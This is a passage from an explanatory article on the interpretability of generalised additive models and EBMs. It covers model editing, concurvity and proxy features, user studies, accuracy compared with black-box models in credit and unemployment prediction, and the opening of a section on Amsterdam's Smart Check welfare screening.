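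*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) uses these sums to find where a new model departs most from a reference model that people already trust, such as an established credit score or a small decision tree that experts have approved. A decision tree sorts applicants into groups and makes one prediction for each group, so a program can compare that prediction with the GAM's highest and lowest scores within the group. The largest gap over all groups is the maximum deviation. The program also returns the feature values that produce this gap, which are often more useful than its size. Auditors choose which applicants to include, from every conceivable applicant to only those who closely resemble real records.

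Wei and colleagues compared an EBM with a decision tree on American mortgage applications. The EBM's predicted chance of approval was furthest above the tree's for people with a debt-to-income ratio above 52% who had requested preapproval. The tree gave them a low chance, and an expert might well agree with it. The EBM's prediction was furthest below the tree's for people with incomes of $28,500 or less, debts at 52% of income and loans for the full value of the property. The tree gave them the same 65% chance as the rest of a broad group, and here the EBM was arguably more sensible. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large gap between the models as a reason to investigate rather than as a fault.

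### Questions that are hard to compute

Some questions about a GAM are hard to answer even when the model is easy to read. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyzes how the computing time for different explanations grows with the size of a GAM. In the table, "easy" means that a fast method exists, and "hard" means that no method can be fast in every case if standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP are true.

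| Question | Any GAM, each feature has a short list of values | Splines, continuous features | Neural networks or tree ensembles, continuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees this decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How few features would have to change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is each feature's SHAP value for the score? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
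| What is each feature's SHAP value for the yes-or-no decision? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Can this feature ever change a decision? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The first two questions are easy to answer whenever a program can find the highest and lowest points of each curve. For the applicant whom the bank refused at −1.4, her credit record contributes +0.7 and her debt +0.3. Even with 15 years in the same job, she would score −2.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −1.6, so her record and debt together guarantee a refusal, though neither does alone. Clearing her debt would be enough to reverse the decision, because she would then score −2.2.

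If a curve comes from a neural network and the feature is continuous, finding the curve's highest point can be hard. Bassan and colleagues classify EBMs the same way, treating their curves as ensembles of trees. This matters less in practice, because a program can read the highest and lowest values from an EBM's table of bins. Bassan and colleagues recommend dividing features into bins as a remedy.

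An auditor learns nothing from a SHAP value for the score that the graph doesn't already show. If the features are independent, the SHAP value equals the height of the centred curve. The yes-or-no decision is harder to explain because the cutoff means that the features' contributions no longer simply add up. Rounding the model's numbers can help, since a program can then count how many combinations of feature values lead to each total without listing them all.

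Anyone can see whether a feature enters the score, but the last question in the table is whether it can change a decision. A curve that moves the score by at most 0.1 can do so only if the other features leave somebody within 0.1 of the cutoff. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion combinations to check, and no shortcut works for every model. These are worst-case results for GAMs without pairwise terms, so a particular model may still be manageable.

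### Editing a curve by hand

A developer who finds a fault in a curve can redraw it without retraining the model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for doing this. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, replace it with a straight line or force it to rise steadily. The program shows how the edit affects accuracy and which people it affects, and logs every change.

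A doctor on the team edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The curve for temperature had a small dip at 103–104°F, possibly because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked. The doctor flattened the dip so it could not make a sick child look healthier.

In the pneumonia model, the team set the effect of asthma to zero and gave patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones. The second edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. But it affected 28 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, and the model wrongly predicted death for two more of them. Overall accuracy is a poor check on such an edit because it mostly reflects predictions for people the edit doesn't affect.

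The team also smoothed out the jump at 86, whose cause Caruana and colleagues had not determined. This raised the predicted risk for people in their early eighties, which the team considered the safer mistake. In lending, the same kind of edit would lead lenders to refuse some people a loan.

Wang and colleagues also gave seven data scientists the program and a model of loan repayment. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay, and five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people might have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt". Another would not change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that developers could add any relationship they liked, and Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot stop someone from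 deliberately manipulating a model. An auditor should therefore ask for the original curves and the log of edits as well as the final graphs.

Editing a graph cannot fix every fault. Chen and colleagues could repair the heart-rate curve by lowering its empty stretch to the level of patients whose rate was missing, but they could not repair the dip in the P/F ratio curve, because healthy and sick patients had the same value and no single height was right for both.

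An edit can also remove a fault from one graph while leaving it in others. Suppose a developer deletes asthma from the pneumonia data and retrains the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature can change the curves of features correlated with it. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also in the data, so their curves could then include some of the benefit of intensive care, and there would no longer be an asthma graph in which to spot the problem. Setting the asthma curve to zero after training avoids that transfer but leaves the other curves unchanged, so an asthmatic patient with chronic lung disease would still get a falsely low score.

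Hsiao and colleagues met this problem in their earthquake model, which had flaws in pairwise maps as well as single curves. They redrew three curves and parts of the three maps that linked them. Accuracy on the test sites fell from 80% to 75%, and false alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of sites. At one riverside site where the ground had not slid, one map's contribution went from −3.7 to +3.2, and the correct prediction became wrong. They argue that the original model was right for the wrong reason, because it compensated for the missing soil data. This is plausible, but the edited model still lacks those data and makes more mistakes.

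## When do the graphs mislead?

A GAM's graphs describe one model exactly, but they can mislead an auditor who takes them as a description of the data, or of what would happen to a person whose circumstances changed.

### Equal accuracy, different graphs

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, tested how much the graphs depend on the training method. They trained nine kinds of additive model on each of ten datasets from medicine, criminal justice, finance and retail. The datasets had 457 to 284,807 cases and 6 to 57 features. Four methods were almost equally accurate, with average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866. These were splines, the EBM, another boosted-tree method, and FLAM, which penalises every change between neighbouring values and so produces flat graphs with few steps.

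Their graphs could still contradict each other. One dataset, COMPAS, covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is named after a commercial risk score discussed in a later section. The models used six features to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The spline and FLAM graphs showed a clear effect of race. A variant of the EBM showed almost none, although its AUC was nearly the same (0.745, against 0.743 for the spline and 0.742 for FLAM). The spline and FLAM disagreed on the effect of length of stay, with risk rising steeply in the spline's graph and staying flat in FLAM's.

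Chang and colleagues write that there is "no easy way to judge" which model is closer to the true causes. They did run a test with a known answer, in which they trained a GAM on real data, replaced the real outcomes with its predictions, and checked whether other methods could recover its curves. Each method did best when the data came from its own kind of model. The tree methods produced a sudden jump at a systolic blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth. Chang and colleagues still recommend tree-based GAMs overall, because splines and FLAM missed real jumps in the data. One of them, Rich Caruana, helped develop the EBM.

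Even a single method can produce many different graphs. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues trained 92 EBMs to predict demand for rental bikes. They varied the number of bins and pairwise terms, left out minor features, and forced some curves to move in only one direction. Every model explained at least 83% of the variation in demand, but the graphs ranged from a few coarse steps to detailed, jagged curves.

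The best response is to fit several kinds of model and compare them. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, did this for Californian house prices with four unrelated methods. The curves agreed wherever data were plentiful and separated only at extreme values. He concludes that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished training. The race graphs suggest that such disagreement could also arise because one method tends to use few features. Di Cecco also notes that methods can agree partly because they all tend to produce smooth curves, so agreement does not prove that the curves are right.

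### Why a model with few features can look unbiased

The EBM variant that showed almost no effect of race always updates the curve for the most informative feature next, instead of taking the features in turn. When two features carry similar information, the model attributes most of their shared effect to the slightly more informative one. If postcode is correlated with race, for example, the curve for postcode can include a racial difference while the graph for race stays nearly flat, and an auditor who looked only at the graph for race would miss it.

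Such a model can also ignore a feature that matters only to a small group, since ignoring it barely affects overall accuracy. Chang and colleagues compared the two versions of the EBM by cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model gives the actual outcome a low probability. They used the COMPAS data and the Adult data, American census records from 1994 used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

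| Data | Group | People | Change in loss with the version that favours few features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Everyone | 6,172 | +0.49% |
| COMPAS | White | 2,103 | −0.02% |
| COMPAS | Black | 3,175 | +0.72% |
| COMPAS | Asian | 31 | +6.48% |
| COMPAS | Native American | 11 | −2.26% |
| Adult | Everyone | 32,561 | +5.27% |
| Adult | White | 27,816 | +5.17% |
| Adult | "Other" | 271 | +19.05% |
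| Adult | Men | 21,790 | +4.78% |
| Adult | Women | 10,771 | +7.39% |

The most striking figures come from very small groups. The COMPAS data include only 31 Asian defendants (0.5%), so a 15% test set would contain about five. For the 11 Native American defendants, the version with few features did better. In the Adult data, loss for the 271 people in the group "Other" (0.8%) rose from 0.137 to 0.164, still far below the overall average. The result for women is less striking but is based on more than 10,000 people, so it is better evidence that favouring few features can harm one group more than another.

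Chang and colleagues suggest looking for bias with a model that spreads its effects over many features, then having people investigate whatever it shows. An auditor should also ask for the accuracy in each group and the group's size.

### Two features that share one effect

When features are correlated, a model can divide their combined effect between them in many ways. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loans. Of the borrowers, 490 were under 30 and had a short credit record, and 490 were older and had a long one. Only ten older borrowers had a short record, and only ten younger ones had a long record. Here are three models, all with a constant of −2.0.

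| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of a short record | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Contribution of being under 30 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Risk: under 30, short record (490 people) | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Risk: 30 or over, long record (490 people) | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Risk: 30 or over, short record (10 people) | 23% | 17% | 40% |
| Risk: under 30, long record (10 people) | 12% | 17% | 6% |

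The models give identical predictions for 980 of the 1,000 borrowers. If two of the ten older people with short records and one of the ten younger people with long records defaulted, the three models' average losses would differ by no more than about 0.001. Yet the graph for age shows no effect in model A, a penalty for young people in model B and an advantage for them in model C.

This is concurvity, the degree to which a combination of shape functions can reproduce another one in the model. In this example, being under 30 is almost the same as having a short record, so a model can add any amount to one contribution and subtract it from the other with little effect on its accuracy. Di Cecco points to the same problem in the house-price data, where the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. The data determine the sum of the two curves well, but not each curve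 separately.

Even with concurvity, the graphs correctly show how the bank's own model scores applicants. If the bank uses model C, an older applicant with a short record gets an estimated risk of 40%. But the auditor can't conclude from model C that young people are safer borrowers, or that the bank's young customers get lower risk estimates. Under all three models, the average estimated risk is about 23% for people under 30 and 12% for everyone else. The auditor should therefore compare groups' total scores as well as read the curve for age.

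### Measuring and reducing concurvity

*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) measures concurvity by calculating each feature's contribution for every person in the data, then averaging the absolute correlations between contributions over all pairs of features. In the example above, the result is 0.96 for models B and C and zero for model A, where age contributes nothing. The R package mgcv has its own measures for splines. Insurance regulators have begun to ask for such figures, as a later section describes.

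An average correlation over all pairs of features can hide a serious problem. In a model with 20 features, if one of the 190 pairs had a correlation of 0.96 and the rest had none, the average would be only 0.005. An auditor should ask for the highest correlations as well.

Siems and colleagues reduce concurvity by adding their measure of it to the quantity that training minimises, which penalises correlated contributions. On Californian house prices, this cut concurvity from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the typical prediction error by about 10%. The contributions of population and number of households, which had largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, both became small. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed.

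The penalty makes the graphs easier to read, but it does not show which feature determines the outcome. When two features in an artificial dataset were identical, the penalised model used one or the other, depending on its random starting weights. When the correlation was instead 0.9, the model was more likely to use the feature that determined the outcome. In the lending example, the penalty would favour model A, but it would equally favour a model that gave the whole 0.8 to age.

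Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, also object that the penalty targets correlation, which captures only straight-line relationships. In their test, the two curves remained nonlinearly related even after the penalty had reduced their correlation.

A developer can also drop redundant features, but this choice may be arbitrary too. Zhang, Martinelli and John generated artificial data with seven features, in which the outcome depended directly on X₁, X₅ and X₆. X₅ was almost exactly the square of X₃. A neural additive model with the three correct features had a typical error of 0.528. When they replaced X₅ with X₃, the error was 0.539. The difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. They conclude that experts should see several good models instead of one.

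*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* offers a more systematic way to do this. It approximates the set of all GAMs whose fit, including a penalty for complexity, is close to the best, and then calculates the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in that set. Every good model relies on the feature if the lowest value is large, and none does if the highest is small. In the lending example, the importance of age would range from zero to a substantial value, so we could not settle the question with these 1,000 loans. We would need more loans to older people with short records, or younger people with long ones.

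### Why deleting a protected feature is not enough

Suppose the bank deletes age from its data and retrains the model. The contribution of a short credit record would be close to 0.8, as in model A. The average estimated risk would still be about 23% for people under 30 and 12% for older people, because credit record would act as a proxy for age, meaning that it carries information about age even though the model does not use age directly. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, the deletion mainly removes the graph that an auditor would have checked. In a real model, the effect could spread over many features, such as postcode, job tenure and type of housing, and each curve would show only a small, plausible-looking part of it.

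If the bank sets the curve for age to zero to stop using age, but doesn't retrain the model, the results can be worse for the young applicants it meant to protect. In model C, this edit would remove the −0.8 but leave the +1.6 for a short record, so the estimated risk of most young applicants would rise from 23% to 40%.

Chang and colleagues also retrained their ordinary EBM without protected features. On the COMPAS data, removing race raised the overall loss by only 0.10%, but the model may have relied on other features in its place, so the small change does not show that race was irrelevant. On the Adult data, removing sex raised the loss by 5.78% for women and 1.54% for men.

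If the auditor may lawfully use the protected feature, it is therefore better to train a second model that includes it and compare the two models. If the curve for credit record becomes much flatter when age is included, credit record was partly standing in for age in the first model. Concurvity limits this test, since the second model in the lending example could turn out like A, B or C. The auditor can still compare average scores and error rates across groups, which requires knowing each person's group but not how much each feature contributed to the score.

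A proxy may also be a legitimate predictor. People with short credit records might default more often at any age, in which case a difference between age groups would reflect a real difference in risk. The curves can't show whether the law allows the bank to use the feature anyway.

### What a curve leaves out about change

A shape function shows how the score would change if one feature had a different value, not how the person's actual risk would change. Chang and colleagues found that an EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure in intensive care patients dips near 175, 200 and 225. They attribute the dips to more aggressive treatment above these thresholds, the same explanation that Lengerich and colleagues gave for sodium. Raising someone's blood pressure from 174 to 176 would not make them safer. The dips themselves are also uncertain, because the tree methods produced a drop at 175 and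 a jump at 225 even when the true curve was smooth.

Two accurate models of Zhang, Martinelli and John's artificial data each omit a real cause. The model with X₁, X₅ and X₆ has no curve for X₃, although changing X₃ would change X₅ and so the outcome. The model that uses X₃ instead of X₅ has no curve for X₅, although X₅ affects the outcome directly. In both cases, it would be wrong to conclude from the missing curve that the feature has no influence.

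The refused applicant from the first section faces a similar difficulty. The bank can tell her exactly what score she would have with less debt and everything else unchanged. But if she took a better-paid job to pay off the debt, her time in the same job would go back to zero, which would raise her score. The bank also can't infer from the curve that paying off the debt would make her more likely to repay the new loan, since people with little debt may differ from her in other ways. The curves are enough to answer questions about the score, but finding out whether a change would affect repayment takes an experiment or outside knowledge about causes.

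### Do people read the graphs correctly?

Readers can also misunderstand a correct graph, or fail to work out what it implies. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested this on AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan, 36 of whom gave usable answers. Each participant saw the weights of a two-feature logistic regression, an example input and the resulting probability. They then had to say whether changing one feature would raise or lower the probability, and by roughly how much.

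Most participants could tell the direction of the change from the sign of the weight. When asked about the size of the change, participants most often answered "don't know", and those who chose a number were usually wrong. This is probably because the weights are in log-odds.

As a remedy, Dervovic and colleagues replace the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability with a straight line:

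risk = ½ + score / 5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

Of all functions made of three straight pieces, this one is the closest to the original by squared error. It works without retraining on any GAM that has no pairwise terms. Each point of log-odds now adds about 19 percentage points of risk for everyone whose result stays between 0 and 1. The refused applicant's score of −1.4 becomes a risk of 23% instead of 20%. Her short credit record accounts for 13.5 percentage points of this, and without it her risk would be about 10%, below the bank's limit of 15%.

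With the linear version, most answers about the size of the change were correct, a share 23 to 50 percentage points higher than with logistic regression (95% confidence interval). The comparison was somewhat unfair to logistic regression, because participants did not know what kind of model they were looking at and so had no reason to convert log-odds into probabilities. They also read weights rather than curves. Still, most of them knew how to build models, unlike most loan applicants.

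On public credit and bankruptcy data, the straight line lowered the AUC of more flexible additive models by only about 0.003. Its main weakness is that it turns every risk below about 7% into zero and every risk above about 93% into 100%. On Lending Club data, about 80% of the more flexible models' predictions fell in these ranges. A bank that lends to anyone whose risk is below 15% could accept this, but an insurer that has to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 5% could not. An auditor can avoid the problem by using a calculator that converts the exact score into a probability.

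Reading a curve is also harder for some people than GAM developers may assume. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) recruited 83 people online and gave them five basic questions about line graphs. They excluded the 26 people, nearly a third, who did not answer all five correctly. The remaining 57 rated how much mental effort various GAM curves required. The number of peaks and valleys in a curve explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. Developers could use this count to choose the simplest of several equally accurate models. But the study measured effort, not understanding, and a smoother curve might omit a jump that an auditor needs to see.

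People may also overestimate how much they have learned from the graphs. Rosenberger and colleagues asked 108 people with management experience to play managers of a bike-rental company and draw five business conclusions from an EBM's graphs. The participants had completed a tutorial and rated the models as very useful, but their conclusions scored on average less than 2 out of 6 for being specific, relevant to the business and analytically complex. Most simply described the plots. Giving some participants a model matched to their preferences made no significant difference. The scoring did not measure whether a conclusion was correct, so the study shows that the conclusions were shallow but not whether people misread the curves.

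Pairwise terms make the graphs harder to read. In one EBM of bike rentals, a reader has to combine a curve and seven maps to see the effect of the time of day. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes drawing several curves for the same feature instead, each of which applies under a simple condition. At 8 am, for example, its model adds 246 rentals on working days and subtracts 122 on days off. A plain GAM would average these two patterns into a single curve that fits neither kind of day.

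In a test with 25 people, participants answered 54% of questions correctly with the conditional curves and 34% with an ordinary curve and heatmaps. Among the 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65% and 31%, so expertise did not help with the heatmaps. The study was small, and everyone used the two formats in the same order, so practice may have affected the result. Even with the conditional curves, participants got nearly half of the questions wrong. The questions asked how the prediction would change at a different hour. A program can calculate that exactly from the same model, so an auditor does not need to read the answer off a graph.

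## How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

If a GAM predicts default less accurately than a black box would, a bank that uses the GAM will make more bad loans or turn away more people who would have repaid. Many developers assume that any readable model will be less accurate than a black box. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagreed in a widely cited 2019 paper arguing that high-stakes decisions should use readable models. Her first main claim, as Räz (2025) summarizes it in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, is that explanations of black boxes are misleading because they do not faithfully reflect how the black boxes make predictions. Her second is that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth, because readable models are often just as accurate. Räz accepts the first claim and tests the second.

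### A million Swiss jobseekers

The test uses Swiss records of 1.03 million unemployment cases from 2014 to 2019, with 57 features such as age, previous income, language skills and last job. The task was to predict who would draw benefits in every one of their first 12 months, which about 20% of people did. Employment offices in several countries use such predictions to decide whom to support, though Switzerland does not.

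Räz compared two readable models with three black boxes. The readable models were logistic regression and an EBM with 30 pairwise terms. The black boxes, all made of decision trees, were a random forest, gradient boosting, and XGBoost, a faster version of gradient boosting. Each model learned from one year's records and predicted the next year's outcomes. Räz did not use the 2019 data until the rest of the study was complete.

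The table gives each model's AUC, here the chance that it ranks someone who became long-term unemployed above someone who did not.

| Year predicted | Logistic regression | EBM | Random forest | Gradient boosting | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.7523 | 0.7681 | 0.7565 | 0.7684 | 0.7750 |
| 2016 | 0.7496 | 0.7674 | 0.7560 | 0.7721 | 0.7739 |
| 2017 | 0.7482 | 0.7630 | 0.7518 | 0.7686 | 0.7706 |
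| 2018 | 0.7443 | 0.7607 | 0.7490 | 0.7670 | 0.7697 |
| 2019 (final test) | 0.7589 | 0.7593 | 0.7435 | 0.7504 | 0.7619 |

The EBM came close to XGBoost every year but never matched it. The gap in AUC was 0.0065 to 0.0090 in the first four years and 0.0026 in 2019. Of 10,000 random pairs of people from 2019, XGBoost would order about 7,619 correctly and the EBM about 7,593. Tuning would have raised XGBoost's average AUC by about 0.002. More pairwise terms would have improved the EBM slightly, but Räz limited their number to keep the model readable.

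Räz concludes that Rudin's claim about accuracy is not entirely correct. That is fair, although a gap this small hardly contradicts the word "often". The EBM also beat the random forest in all five years, and most employment agencies that use a black box use a random forest. If their data resemble the Swiss data, they are using an opaque model without gaining any accuracy.

The 2019 results also leave it unclear whether an agency needs an EBM. Logistic regression was the weakest model in each of the first four years, but in 2019 it came within 0.0004 of the EBM, and Räz does not know why. An agency that already uses logistic regression would want to see more than one such year before deciding whether to switch.

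None of these models predicts long-term unemployment well. To find 80% of the people who will become long-term unemployed, an office using a 30-feature EBM would have to flag about 49% of all jobseekers, and about two-thirds of those flagged would be false alarms. Real performance could be worse, because Räz could not establish when offices recorded some of the features. If they recorded some of them late, the data may already contain hints of the outcome, which would make all five models look more accurate than they are.

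### The price of a shorter, smoother model

An EBM with 57 curves and 30 maps is a lot to read, so Räz measured how much accuracy it lost when simplified. Starting from the model trained on 2014 data, Räz removed the least important features five at a time. Removing a third of them reduced accuracy only a little. With five features left, and about half as many pairs, the AUC was just below 0.74, compared with 0.768 for the full model.

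Five facts about a person therefore provide most of the predictive power. But the loss of about 0.03 is four times the gap between the full EBM and XGBoost in the same year, and the five-feature model did worse than logistic regression with all the features. In this case, cutting features reduced predictive power far more than giving up complex interactions did.

The EBM's curve for insured income was jagged, with a sharp drop and a spike at the lowest incomes that an expert judged to be artefacts. Räz replaced the curve with a smooth spline, in which risk rises up to about 4,000 francs, falls until about 6,000 and then rises again. Smoothing this curve and three others lowered the AUC a little, most noticeably for 2016. Two of those three were the curves for age and months of past contributions, and Räz thinks the rules on who can claim benefits shaped both. The smoothing may therefore have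 removed some real steps along with the noise.

### Where the gap is wider

*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) compared EBMs with XGBoost on other public datasets, using 1,000 random splits of each dataset. The EBMs had no pairwise terms. The first three rows of the table show AUC, and the last three show R², the share of an amount's variation that a model explains.

| Prediction | Linear or logistic regression | EBM without pairs | XGBoost |
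|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.928 |
| Response to a bank's marketing | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| Credit risk (German Credit) | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| House prices in Ames, Iowa | 0.844 | 0.916 | 0.932 |
| House prices in California | 0.591 | 0.771 | 0.838 |
| Quality of white wine | 0.287 | 0.419 | 0.458 |

The EBM closed 60% to 82% of the accuracy gap between the linear model and XGBoost. The remaining gap was small for the Adult data and substantial for Californian house prices, where the EBM left 23% of the variation unexplained and XGBoost left 16%.

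XGBoost's lead was smaller when data were missing or noisy. Zhao and Welsch deleted half of the test entries in three of their classification datasets, and in a separate test added random noise to half of the numbers. XGBoost's average lead in AUC fell from 0.011 on the original data to about 0.007 with the missing values and 0.004 with the noise. Banks and welfare offices often have incomplete records, so tests on clean data may overstate what they would gain from a black box.

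A plain GAM loses the most accuracy when features interact strongly. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* demonstrates this with artificial data. When the effect of one feature depended on the sign of one other, a plain EBM had an R² of 0.731, and adding pairwise terms raised it to 0.979. When the effect depended on the signs of two others, the plain EBM had an R² of 0.476 and the version with pairwise terms 0.711. The paper's own model, which fits separate curves for different conditions, reached 0.990.

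On real data, the same paper found that XGBoost beat the plain EBM on 12 of 14 datasets for predicting an amount, but on only 5 of 10 for predicting a category. Part of this difference may come from how the paper scored category predictions. It used the share of correct answers, which stays the same when a risk estimate improves without changing the predicted category.

These results qualify the more optimistic conclusion of Zschech and colleagues, who found no strict trade-off on their twelve datasets. When the models predicted categories, the best additive model was never more than 0.012 behind in F1, a score that combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. But this compares the best of five additive models with the best of six others on each dataset, and a developer cannot know in advance which model will do best. One of the five also mixes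 all the features in each graph, which Zschech and colleagues consider hard to interpret. When the models predicted amounts, the largest gap was 0.019, on the bike-rental data. There the EBM's typical error was 0.060, almost 50% larger than XGBoost's 0.041.

### A new kind of competitor

XGBoost is no longer the strongest benchmark for accuracy. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance to work with tables in general. Given past cases from a new dataset as context, it predicts new ones without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested two such models alongside EBMs and boosted trees on four collections of classification datasets.

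The EBM's average accuracy ranged from 2.0 percentage points below that of CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree model overall, to 0.1 points above it. The EBM trailed the foundation model TabICLv2 in all four collections, by 1.4 to 5.1 points. On 119 datasets where the task was to predict an amount, the typical error as a share of the outcome's spread was 0.60 for the EBM, 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.48 for TabICLv2.

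The classification tests allowed at most 1,600 training cases. This may favour foundation models, since a model already trained on many tables needs fewer examples. The results therefore apply more to a small lender or a single hospital than to a national employment service with a million records. They also concern only tables, and a later section covers images and text.

Eisenberg and colleagues propose a compromise. For each new case, their method uses the foundation model to find similar past cases and then fits a simple linear rule. Its accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2's. But the rule changes from case to case, so there is no single set of curves to inspect. A feature with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction because it may influence which past cases count as similar, so an auditor could not use the weights to confirm that postcode plays no part.

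### Credit scoring

Credit data give mixed results. XGBoost led by 0.023 on German Credit, but the EBM beat it in a larger test. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) used loans from Lending Club, an American platform on which people lent to each other. The models learned from loans made up to July 2015 and predicted defaults on loans made between then and the end of 2018. The AUC was 0.674 for the EBM, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression.

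Schwartz and colleagues did not tune the models extensively, so XGBoost might have caught up with more effort, but all three scores lie within 0.01 of each other, which suggests that added complexity gains little on these data. Ten of the 87 features were enough to nearly match the full EBM, and adding nine pairwise terms improved F1 by at most 0.4%. A bank with similar data could use a GAM with ten curves and no pairwise terms, which an auditor could read in an afternoon.

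### The economic case for complex models

Suppose a regulator worries that lenders' models treat some applicants badly. It could require models simple enough to read in full, or it could allow complex ones and audit them. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, use economic theory to work out which is better. Their audit has three steps:

1. The regulator chooses a few features, such as five out of 500.
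2. It summarises the lender's model by fitting a linear regression of the model's scores on those features.
3. It requires the regression's coefficients to match those it would get from its own preferred model. The lender may do as it likes with everything the summary does not capture.

The audit is better for the regulator when the following holds:

error in summarising (lender's ideal score − regulator's ideal score) < error in summarising (regulator's ideal score)

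Each error is the average squared error that remains after the best linear regression on the permitted features. The left side is the disagreement that the audit misses, and the right side is the accuracy that a simple model gives up. Suppose a lender and a regulator disagree only about home-equity loans, which the lender sees as a good sign and the regulator, worried about a recession, sees as a bad one. An audit that includes this feature captures the whole disagreement, so the left side is zero and a ban on complex models only reduces accuracy. If their disagreement involves hundreds of features in complicated ways, a five-feature summary will miss most of it, and the ban may be better.

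Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 features. The complex model was XGBoost and the simple one was a linear regression on five features. In one test, the regulator wanted to reduce the difference in approval rates between majority and minority applicants. A general audit used the five features that best predicted repayment, and a targeted audit used the five that best predicted whether an applicant belonged to a minority.

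| Lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

With the targeted audit, the gap nearly disappeared and predictions of repayment were more accurate than the simple model's. The targeted audit also did better than the simple model the regulator would have chosen, which had a gap of 1.00 points and an error of 0.1142.

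In a second test, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. Compared with the lender's simple model, the targeted audit reduced the error in bad times from 0.196 to 0.156 but raised it in good times from 0.104 to 0.125. The recession was hypothetical. Blattner and colleagues assumed that every recently rejected applicant would default in bad times and none would in good times.

### Does the argument count against GAMs?

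The result depends heavily on what "simple" means. Blattner and colleagues' simple model used five features and fitted only straight lines. They did not test a GAM, which can fit curves and use many more features. Using a GAM instead makes the right side of the inequality smaller and weakens the case against requiring a readable model. The Swiss results support this, since the EBM lost much more accuracy when Räz cut it to five features than the full EBM lost relative to XGBoost. With a GAM as the alternative, the economic argument is strongest where interactions matter a great deal, as with the Californian houses.

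The theory also assumes that the regulator knows how the features relate to repayment and what the lender wants, and that it receives an honest summary. To set the required coefficients in the credit test, the regulator had to build its own complex model from the same data. It also needed to know who belonged to a minority, which the researchers estimated from names and addresses. A regulator with fewer resources may find it easier to read a GAM.

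Rudin's first claim, that explanations of black boxes do not faithfully reflect them, applies to this audit. Many different models can produce the same five coefficients, and two applicants who look the same in the summary may get very different scores. Blattner and colleagues accept this loss of information because their regulator wants good results on average, but a refused applicant cannot learn from such a summary what counted against her.

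A targeted audit also finds only the kind of problem it was designed to find. Nobody on the original pneumonia project would have thought to audit the effect of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues found it because they could look at every curve.

Whether a GAM's readability is worth the lost accuracy depends on the size of the loss. A lender can measure this by training a GAM and a black box on the same records and testing both on later loans. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the European Banking Authority already advises banks that use machine learning to calculate their capital requirements to avoid overly complex models when simpler ones give similar results.

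## What happened when Amsterdam screened welfare applications with one?

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a program to decide which welfare applications an investigator should examine. The department had good reason to be careful, because that same year, news broke that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, faced false accusations over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations.

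Amsterdam chose an EBM because people could understand how it worked. The city kept sensitive characteristics out of the model and tested it for bias before using it. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the stated aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The city abandoned the system in November 2023, after a live pilot in which the model treated groups unequally and worked no better than the caseworkers.

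### The model and its training data

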